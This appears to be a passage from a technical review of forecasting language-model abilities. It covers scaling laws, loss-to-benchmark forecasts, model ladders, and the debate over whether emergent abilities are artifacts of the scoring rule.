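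For the ten largest models, the number of checkpoints in each state accounted for 99% of the variation in final scores. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because there were only ten runs and the two bad ones caused much of the variation. The early departure from the usual path did not give a reliable warning. Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the final scores well, by which point 84% of the training was complete. Another method might predict the scores earlier, or the early history might not contain enough information.

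In experiments on image models, when chance matters depends on what the experimenters changed. Kwok and colleagues took two copies of a model, made one small change to the weights of one, and trained both on the same data in the same order. They then checked whether the loss rose along a straight line between the two final sets of weights, which would show that the copies had settled on different solutions. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make the loss rise, but equally small changes had much less effect only 0.5% of the way through.

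Summers and Dinneen instead trained models identically for a while, then let the random choices differ for the rest of training. Even when the choices differed only after the first 50 of the 500 passes, final accuracy varied almost as much as when the choices differed from the start. So a run can soon become resistant to a single small change while its final accuracy still depends on later chance events. Neither experiment tested at what point in training it is settled whether a language model will gain an ability.

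Later stages of training can make models sensitive again. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a narrower task), the models with the longest earlier training were sometimes the most sensitive to a nudge. A forecast based on the history of the main training run may therefore not hold after fine-tuning.

### Obstacles to measuring PMI in training

No one seems to have published a measurement of PMI for a language model. The closest work, *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), tracks the mutual information between a model's internal representations and its input during the training of OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. It does not show how much a run's past reveals about its future.

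The most obvious obstacle is the cost of training. PMI compares many runs of the same recipe, but developers usually train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) only once from a given recipe. A single success is weak evidence about q, since a recipe that succeeds in only 5% of runs will sometimes succeed the first time. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten runs with 7 billion parameters each, which is large for a repeated experiment but far below the frontier.

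A developer could train many smaller models instead, but each size has its own q, so a forecaster would have to assume that q follows a trend across sizes. That assumption can fail, as it did in the counting task, where the share of successes fell with width before it rose. Some features of a run's history may still carry over between sizes. When van der Wal and colleagues fitted their five states to models with 31, 70 or 160 million parameters, the same states also identified the two bad runs at 410 million. Fitting them to the 14-million-parameter models did not work well.

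The infinite-time formula assumes that a run which lacks the ability will never gain it, but training stops after a set number of steps, and some failed runs might have gained the ability with more training. Developers also usually make weight updates smaller towards the end, so a model may appear to have settled partly because these smaller updates change it more slowly.

Finally, the result depends on what counts as history. A record might contain only benchmark scores, or also the loss on every question, or the weights themselves. Making the record coarser can only lower the PMI or leave it unchanged, because a summary cannot contain information that the full record lacks. In the MMLU experiment, the poorly performing runs had similar accuracies, but their losses fell into separate groups. If membership of those groups affected what the models learned later, a history containing only accuracies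 could miss that effect.

Recording everything, including the exact weights, also creates a mathematical problem. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, a 2020 review, explains that in many networks without random steps, the mutual information between a continuous input and a hidden layer is infinite. Researchers had obtained finite values by rounding the numbers first. A PMI calculated from a model's weights could also depend on how the weights are rounded.

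## From training compute to loss to benchmark score

Because developers usually train a frontier model only once, they forecast its scores from the trend across much smaller models. In the standard method, they first predict loss from training compute, then predict a benchmark score from that loss.

### The two-step forecast

The developer first trains several small models with the data and design planned for the large one, and records the compute, loss and benchmark score of each. The next job is to fit a scaling law to the losses. Forecasters usually add a floor to the simple power law:

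L = E + A / C^α

E is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer spent. The same compute can pay for a large model that reads little text or a small one that reads a lot, so some forecasters replace C with the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The second step links loss to the benchmark score S. Weak models guess and strong ones approach 100%, so forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve:

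S = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here g is the score from guessing, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and k sets how steep the curve is. To forecast the large model's score, the developer puts the planned compute into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

The invented developer from earlier had models with losses of 3.00 at 10²⁰ operations and 2.67 at 10²¹. With no floor, the power law predicts losses of 2.38 at 10²² and 2.12 at 10²³. If the two small models scored 25.6% and 32.8% on an exam with four options per question, a curve with k = 8 and L₀ = 2.40 passes through both scores. It predicts scores of about 66% at 10²² operations and 93% at 10²³.

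### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in score

If the loss forecast of 2.38 is 2% too low, the true loss is about 2.43 and the score is 58%. If it is 2% too high, the score is 73%. The same 2% error at a loss of 3.00 would move the score by less than half a point, because the curve is nearly flat there. In the middle of the curve, each 0.01 increase in loss lowers the score by 1.5 points. The loss of the 300-million-parameter runs described earlier had a standard deviation of 0.008 between seeds, so the choice of seed alone could move the score by about a point.

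The floor is a more serious problem because two losses are too few to determine whether there is one. A law with E = 1.7 fits them just as well as a law with E = 0, but it predicts a loss of 2.42 instead of 2.38 for the next model, which lowers the score forecast from 66% to 59%. At 10²³ operations the gap is larger, with a predicted loss of 2.24 instead of 2.12, and the score forecast drops from 93% to 84%.

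The S-shaped curve may also be wrong. A gentler one, with k = 6 and L₀ = 2.31, gives the small models 26.2% and 32.8%. A 1,000-question exam is too short to distinguish 26.2% from 25.6%, yet this curve forecasts 55% for the next model, 11 points below the first curve's forecast. Both small models sit on the lower bend, where it is hard to tell from their scores how steeply the curve will climb.

A real forecaster would have more than two models and could narrow these ranges, but the same three errors remain.

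### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecasts made before a large model was finished. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The forecast used a power law with a floor, fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The final loss was very close to the forecast.

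OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a benchmark that asks for short Python functions, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. This was a one-step forecast that went straight from compute to a measure of success:

−(average of log pass rate) = a × C^(−b)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. A problem that a model solves once in ten attempts adds 2.3 to the sum used to compute the average, and one solved once in a thousand adds 6.9. A problem that the model never solves would make the average infinite. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts.

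OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how smaller models had done. The graph in the report shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest.

This was impressive for its time, particularly since OpenAI registered the HumanEval forecasts before training ended. But OpenAI did not state the size of the errors and kept GPT-4's compute secret, so outsiders can't check how hard the task was. The forecasts also covered only problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally, which excluded any ability those models lacked entirely.

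The report itself contains a warning about trends. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One of them, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a person was right to take a bet, given the odds and how the bet turned out. The correct answer depends only on the odds. Accuracy had been falling as models grew, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly. GPT-4 reversed it. (Why such trends reverse is a question about how models learn.)

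### Model ladders

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-step forecast in enough detail for others to see where it went wrong. The targets were two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The "ladder" was 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of text. Together they used less than 1% of the compute of the two targets.

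The intermediate measure was the loss on the text of each question's correct answer, which they call task loss. The model's answer to a question was the option whose text had the lowest loss. They fitted the S-shaped curve to about 1,400 checkpoints saved during the ladder's training, after smoothing out some of the noise. They also tried the two steps with general loss, measured on ordinary web text, in place of task loss. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

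| Benchmark | Questions | 7B, task loss | 13B, task loss | 7B, general loss | 13B, general loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
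| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Using task loss, four forecasts are accurate enough for planning, but the two on ARC, a set of school science questions, are not. The main source of error varied by benchmark. On ARC-Easy, the first step predicted a loss 13% too high for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the model did better than forecast. On OpenBookQA, the loss forecast was off by only 1.3%, and most of the error came from the curve that converts loss to benchmark score.

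The steepness of the fitted curve also affected the error in the score forecasts. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the loss forecast was off by 18.5% on CommonsenseQA and 9.4% on ARC-Challenge, but the score forecast was off by 3.5 points on CommonsenseQA and 11.1 points on ARC-Challenge. This is partly because the curve for ARC-Challenge is more than twice as steep.

Predictions based on general loss were far better than those based on task loss for ARC, but worse for MMLU and HellaSwag, the two largest tests. Bhagia and colleagues give sensible reasons for recommending task loss as the safer default, but someone forecasting ARC in advance would have had no clear grounds for choosing general loss. The paper does offer one early warning, which is that the second step tended to have larger errors on benchmarks where the largest ladder model's loss fluctuated between its last ten checkpoints.

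A better link is hard to find because a loss that tracks the score more closely can be harder to forecast. A model picks the right option only if it gives the wrong ones a lower probability. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models place on wrong options. Bhagia and colleagues therefore tried a third measure, a loss that also counts the wrong options. Its actual value predicted the score better, but the values lay in a very narrow range. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy. The forecasts of this loss were not precise enough for so steep a curve, and the prediction error on MMLU rose from under 1 point to about 10.

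### Averages and single tasks

Forecasts of a benchmark's overall score tend to look better than forecasts of its individual tasks. *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) studied MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, which both average over many different tasks. According to *Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025), Owen found that scores follow an S-shaped curve and that forecasts improve when the curve is fitted to more models.

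Gadre and colleagues (2024) also forecast an average, using general loss to predict the mean error over 17 tasks. They had tested their models on many more tasks, and *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 of them individually. Scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to lie near a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, were very noisy, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

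The 39% figure slightly understates how predictable the tasks are, because Lourie and colleagues count a flat stretch followed by a steep rise as irregular, although an S-shaped curve can describe it. But describing the rise afterwards is much easier than forecasting it from the flat part. The researchers also classified the tasks by eye, and all the tasks came from one project. Still, these were established benchmarks and ordinary training data, so a developer can't assume that a particular ability belongs to the minority that scale regularly.

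### When the data or the settings change

A scaling law also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, keeping the models and their scores fixed while changing the text used to measure loss. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same line on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, but when they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text reversed which training data looked better.

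Small differences in set-up also matter. Two research groups tested models on ten of the same benchmarks, but with different architectures, prompts and, in some cases, numbers of answer options. CommonsenseQA scores rose consistently in one group's results but went up and down in the other's. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group's results because that group's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

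Ge and colleagues think the trouble lies in treating every token alike. Most tokens in a worked solution are routine, and a few require the model to have followed the argument. They give each token i a weight w_i and compute

weighted loss = −(1/n) × Σ w_i × log p_i

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the token and n is the number of characters in the text. A small language model assigns the weights. A program repeatedly fits an S-shaped curve from weighted loss to score, then adjusts the weights to bring the models closer to the curve. On reasoning tasks, the heaviest weights fell on tokens that a model can only get right by combining earlier information.

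They fitted this on the smaller models in several open model families and tested it on larger ones from the same families. Based on the square roots of their reported mean squared errors, forecasts typically missed by about 4 points on MMLU, compared with 15 for unweighted loss, and by 8 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 27. On HellaSwag, weighting made the forecast slightly worse.

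These gains are large, but they concern only the second step, from loss to benchmark score. Ge and colleagues measured the large models' losses after training, so a developer would still have to forecast a new model's weighted loss before training it. The comparison also spans model families with different training data, where unweighted loss predicts scores least well. Within a single training recipe, Bhagia and colleagues predicted MMLU scores to within a point without weighting the loss.

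### Going straight from compute to score

If each step adds its own error, a forecaster might do better with one. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fit the score Q to compute directly:

−log Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale Q so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The formula is close to OpenAI's for HumanEval, except that it takes the logarithm of the average score instead of averaging the logarithms. For example, with α = 0.2, a score of 10% would rise to 23%, 40% and 56% with successive tenfold increases in compute.

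Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to those that used less compute, and forecast the scores of the rest. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K. A more flexible formula with a bend in it was more accurate on six of the benchmarks and less accurate on the other six. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7.

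They blame the two-step method's errors on compounding, which is plausible. They also say that two-step fits often matched the small models better and failed only on extrapolation, but in their own averages the two-step fits were worse on the small models too. Poorly chosen curves may therefore explain some of the gap.

Bhagia and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about predicting benchmark scores directly. They merged their two formulas into one and judged it less robust. It is unclear how much less, because they report average errors above 30 points in one place and higher errors on only four of eight tasks in another. The two groups were solving different problems. Krajewski and colleagues trained every model in their main experiments on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute alone determined both model size and the amount of data, and their formula had only two constants to estimate.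 Bhagia and colleagues used between 20 and 200 tokens per parameter for their ladder models, and had to estimate the merged formula's seven constants from 16 finished models.

A direct fit also holds only for one mixture of data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on web text alone, scores on code and mathematics fell to chance regardless of compute. Ge and colleagues found that two series of models trained on different mixtures of the same sources scored differently at the same compute.

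### How small can the small models be?

Researchers have often found that scaling laws based on models below about 100 million parameters are unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that the main cause is poor tuning. Before training, a developer has to choose hyperparameters, such as the size of the adjustments to the weights. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries a few settings at each size will therefore make the smallest models look worse than they should, which distorts the trend.

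Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on a model of 268 million. They found no usable law when they tried 4 or 16 settings per model size. With 64 settings the law was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. Such a search is practical because a model of 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU.

Even with tuning, forecasts far beyond the data remained unreliable. Laws fitted to several independent samples of 128 runs agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, mainly because each gave a different estimate of the floor. In one comparison of two architectures, which one was forecast to perform better at large scale depended on whether both were assumed to have the same floor.

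They recommend using small experiments to compare designs while holding the training data fixed. Models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, so a design that reaches a given loss with less compute is better, even if nobody can predict which abilities will come with that loss. Once the data changes, loss is no longer a reliable proxy for ability. The method is useful for choosing an architecture but offers little help in predicting when a model will learn to add.

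### Why optimistic and pessimistic studies differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. OpenAI dropped the hardest coding problems. Bhagia and colleagues left the BoolQ and WinoGrande benchmarks out of their main eight because the results were noisy. Lourie and colleagues kept nearly everything that Gadre and colleagues had tested. A forecaster can reasonably exclude noisy tests, and can do so before training the large model, but the success rate then applies only to the remaining tests.

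The studies also extrapolate over very different distances. Krajewski and colleagues forecast models with at most 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. The OLMo targets used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model. Distance clearly matters within a single study. When Bhagia and colleagues cut their ladder to 0.1% of the smaller target's compute, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Their errors were also larger when they used the full ladder to forecast a 32-billion-parameter model. Distance explains less of the difference in accuracy between studies, because OpenAI extrapolated furthest and reported some of the best results.

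In most of the successful forecasts, the small models already scored above chance. Krajewski and colleagues made this an explicit rule, fitting only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. They warn that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task.

On MMLU, whether the ladder can be used to forecast scores depends on how the model has to answer. In the ladder forecasts, the model's answer was the option whose text had the lowest loss, and small models did better than chance. When the model instead has to name the letter of the right option, small models score at chance, so Bhagia and colleagues could not use the ladder to fit the curve from loss to score. They used checkpoints of the target models themselves, taken up to about halfway through training for the 7-billion-parameter model and a quarter of the way through for the 13-billion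 one. The forecasts were then within half a point, but a developer could have made them only after paying for much of the target model's training.

GPT-3's three-digit addition results would not have met Krajewski and colleagues' rule. Of the seven models below the largest, only the 13-billion-parameter one scored above 5%, and one score is too few to fit the two constants in their formula. If a forecaster ignored the rule and fitted the formula to the 6.7-billion and 13-billion models, the forecast for the largest model would be 82%, close to the true 80%. This fit uses size in place of compute because all the models were trained on the same amount of text. The 2.7-billion model got 15 sums right out of 2,000 and the 6.7-billion model got 18, but using the smaller one instead would lower the forecast to 45%.

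## How the scoring rule creates or hides a jump

Forecasts from small models mostly fail when the small models score zero, or no better than guessing. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often causes these low scores. On their account, the models improve steadily with size, but a harsh rule gives no credit until the improvement is nearly complete.

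### Five tokens in a row

Suppose the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p that a model gives to the correct token is e^(−loss), so p rises smoothly too. Now a tester asks for an answer of five tokens and scores it by exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is

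p × p × p × p × p = p⁵

Token edit distance, a less strict measure, counts the tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. In this example, it is about 5 × (1 − p).

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of tokens wrong | Answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.00 | 0.03% |
| 35% | 3.25 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.50 | 3% |
| 65% | 1.75 | 12% |
| 80% | 1.00 | 33% |
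| 95% | 0.25 | 77% |

From each row to the next, p rises by 15 points and the number of wrong tokens falls by 0.75. The share of fully correct answers rises by half a point at the first step and by 45 points at the last, so only the right-hand column appears to jump.

The score rises at a larger model scale when answers are longer. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) calculates that if the error rate on each part of an answer falls as scale^(−α), an answer with k parts needs about k^(1/α) times the scale of a one-part answer to reach the same high score. With α = 0.5, a five-part answer needs about 25 times the scale.

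Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with p = 0.2 would average 0.64 correct answers out of 2,000, so it will score zero more than half the time and seem to lack the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues add that developers train few large models, which leaves gaps where the curve is steepest.

### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the explanation on arithmetic, using the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to the public, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size, while edit distance, computed from the same outputs, improved smoothly. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance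 on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula implies.

Schaeffer and colleagues then surveyed published results on BIG-Bench, using an emergence score that divides the total rise across model sizes by the typical step between neighbouring sizes. A series that climbs 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 gets a 4, while 1, 2, 3, 4, 50 gets a 49. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 scoring rules produced high emergence scores. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Schaeffer and colleagues do not give the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two rules, which would make the 92% more informative. If most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause.

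They also warn about chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, some combination is likely to show a jump by luck. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, though their own figures multiply to 88,000.)

In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the count jumped. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. These experiments prove that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but not that this happened in any particular language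 model.

### Three claims that people run together

One claim is that the scoring rule partly produced the jump. Another is that a smoother measure would have let someone forecast it. The most ambitious is that no new ability appeared. In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". His paper is more careful and says that it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

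The evidence for the first claim is good, but the third doesn't follow from it. A model with p = 0.5 gets 3% of five-token answers right, and a model with p = 0.95 gets 77%. Someone adding up a bill needs the whole total to be right, so the first model is useless to them and the second is some help. The second model has an ability that the first lacks, however gradually p rose between them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They argue that a smooth alternative measure does not explain the sudden rise in exact match, which is the measure they care about. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best measure depends on what people want from the model.

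The second claim matters most for forecasting, but they did not test it. They plotted all four GPT-3 models together and saw a smooth curve. To make a forecast, they would have had to choose the measure in advance, fit a curve to the three smaller models and predict the largest model's score.

The forecaster would then have to convert p back into the score people want, and small errors grow in this step, as they do between loss and benchmark score. If the forecast for p is 0.90 and the true value is 0.87, exact match drops from 59% to 50%. The formula also assumes errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues say is false. If a model's errors all fell in the same answers, half its answers would be fully right at p = 0.5, instead of the 3% the formula gives.

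GPT-3's three-digit sums allow a rough check. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the cube root of the exact-match score gives the accuracy per digit. This is 11% for the smallest model, 21% for the model with 6.7 billion parameters, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. Accuracy per digit therefore rose by about 9 points over a 54-fold increase in size, then by 23 points with the next doubling. The curve is gentler than the curve for whole answers, but it still bends sharply, and a forecaster who had seen only the first six models would still have missed the rise. This is only an illustration, since some answers have four digits and GPT-3 often writes several digits as one token. Guessing may also account for part of the flat stretch, because a model that knew the first digit and guessed the other two would get 1% of the sums right.

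### Probability on the wrong options

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the model makes a single choice and there are no token probabilities to multiply. The usual rule gives one point if the correct option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used the Brier score, a smoother measure. It sums the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. On BIG-Bench tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

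A year later, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the Brier score does little to help forecasters. For five model families and twelve benchmarks, they measured how closely the score on each question tracked training compute across the models in a family, at every stage of the score's calculation. The results on ARC-Challenge were as follows.

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. For about 90% of the questions, the correlation with compute is above 0.75.
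2. Turn the logarithm into an ordinary probability. The ranking of the models stays the same, and so does the rank correlation.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, to get the correct option's share. Now only about 40% of the questions have a correlation above 0.75.
4. Turn the shares into a Brier score. Little changes.
5. Turn the shares into right or wrong. The correlation falls again.

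Most of the predictability is lost at the third stage, when the score begins to depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose the correct option out of four has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the others have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probability of the wrong options usually rises with compute along with that of the correct one, but for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

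This weakens the 2023 paper's advice that continuous measures are probably better for forecasting. The Brier score is continuous, but it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, as accuracy does. The follow-up suggests forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but leaves open whether this can be done.

It also says that the fluctuations do not cancel out when a tester averages over many questions. The arithmetic is correct, but the average can still be predictable even when the correlation on single questions is weak. Bhagia and colleagues forecast average MMLU scores to within a point by fitting a curve from loss to score, which accounts for the typical effect of the wrong options without tracking each one.

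### Sampling until the model succeeds

A forecaster who insists on exact match can measure it more finely, as Hu and colleagues do with a method called PassUntil. The model samples answers to each question until r of them pass a program's check, where r is 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. With r = 1, a model that first succeeds on its 5,000th attempt has an estimated pass rate of 0.02%, whereas a test with one attempt would almost certainly have recorded a failure. To save computing, Hu and colleagues stop after about 100,000 attempts.

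They expect the pass rate to depend on the number of parameters N as

pass rate = e^(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α are constants to estimate. This has the same form as OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4's coding scores. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

log(−log pass rate) = log c − α × log N

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. They fitted the formula to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the pass rates of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They tried fitting one curve to the average over a whole test, then a separate curve to each question. For questions that were too hard to measure, they used the loss on the correct answer instead.

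| Test | Actual pass rate | Forecast, one curve | Forecast, a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code-only series | 5.990% | 6.550% (9% too high) | 5.987% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.279% | 5.191% (21% too high) | 4.402% (3% too high) |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% (9% too high) | 0.352% (2% too high) |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% (9% too low) | 0.311% (19% too high) |

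The abstract reports the 0.05% error, the lowest of the four. On Emoji Movie, where the model names a film from a row of emojis, fitting separate curves made the forecast worse. The large model also had only 1.6 times the parameters of the largest model in the fit, and its pass rate never exceeded 6%. The forecasts therefore cover only the flat early part of the curve and do not test whether the method can locate the steep part.

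PassUntil shows that a score of zero can hide a trend. Researchers often cite Emoji Movie as an emergent ability, but small models improved steadily on it at pass rates too low for an ordinary test to distinguish from zero. The method doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because a 25% success rate from guessing would hide such small improvements.

Not every task followed the straight line. On five of eight tasks that ask a model to pick up an odd pattern from a few examples, the curve bent because progress sped up as models grew, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. The other three tasks were so hard that the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues found a formula that fits the bent curves, based on the idea that a model contains several competing mechanisms, but they say that they fitted these curves and did not predict them.

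They also prove that if each step of a task follows the formula, progress on the whole task can slow down relative to the straight line but cannot speed up. Multiplying across many tokens can therefore delay a rise and make exact match look steep, but it cannot explain a curve that bends upwards by this measure. GPT-3's results on three-digit sums bend upwards too. Each doubling of size cut −log(score) by about 5% up to 6.7 billion parameters, and by nearly half from there to 175 billion.

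### Tasks that stay at chance

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the main reply to the 2023 paper. They trained more than 30 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared loss with scores on twelve benchmarks. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in both languages), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed.

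Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exams with continuous measures. The average probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement did not reflect any ability to answer the questions. On a four-option exam, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has a Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 0.25 has a score of 0.75, although neither uses the question. The early improvement only brought their models to 0.75.

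Du and colleagues think the same thing happened with LaMDA. They calculate that only the largest model did better than guessing on the four tasks where the jumps had disappeared, assuming they are right about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores. They have a similar objection to a 2023 study by Xia and colleagues, in which the probability of the correct answer rose smoothly on almost every BIG-Bench task. The wrong answers were also becoming more probable, and the probabilities of correct and wrong answers diverged only late in training. A smooth measure can hide a stretch where performance on the task is flat by recording progress on something else.

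This reply has several weaknesses. Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually past the threshold, so their result supports a flat start but not a leap. They used continuous measures only for the exams. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so a pass rate well below 0.1% would usually register as zero, and PassUntil might have found a trend at such low rates.

Question format also matters. Bhagia and colleagues' small models scored at chance on MMLU only when they had to answer with a letter. Part of the threshold may therefore come from learning to match answers to their letters, and the models' knowledge may have been growing before they learned to do this.

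A forecaster can use the threshold once somebody has found it. The hypothetical developer from earlier, whose loss falls by 11% with every tenfold increase in compute, would reach a loss of 2.2 at about 5 × 10²² operations. But Du and colleagues found the threshold by training models that crossed it, and they warn that it would not carry over directly to different training text or a different way of splitting text into tokens. A developer with new data would therefore not know the threshold in advance.

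### Sudden steps inside a smooth average

More recent work has looked for jumps that a scoring rule could not have produced. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a reported jump remains when researchers use a continuous score, vary the prompts, remove worked examples, and analyze easy and hard questions separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of measure explains only some reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in the loss on single examples. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training. However, these measures describe features of the language, such as word length and vocabulary, so the changes don't show that the model gained an ability.

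The clearest test comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used the same five small model sizes as van der Wal and colleagues, again with ten seeds each, and tracked the probability of a single correct token through training. In one task, the model must continue a repeating sequence of numbers. Neither the length of the answer nor a pass mark can create a jump here, but the probability still stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints.

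Two features of the measurement could still exaggerate the jump. The checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart, so a change that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous. Probability is also a nonlinear function of loss. If the loss on a token fell steadily from 7 to 0, its probability would be only 5% when the loss reached 3, and most of the rise would come after that. But Baherwani and colleagues also trained a small model on an artificial task in which each output digit depends on three of sixteen input digits. In that task, the loss itself stayed level for long periods between sharp drops, as the model learned one output digit at a time.

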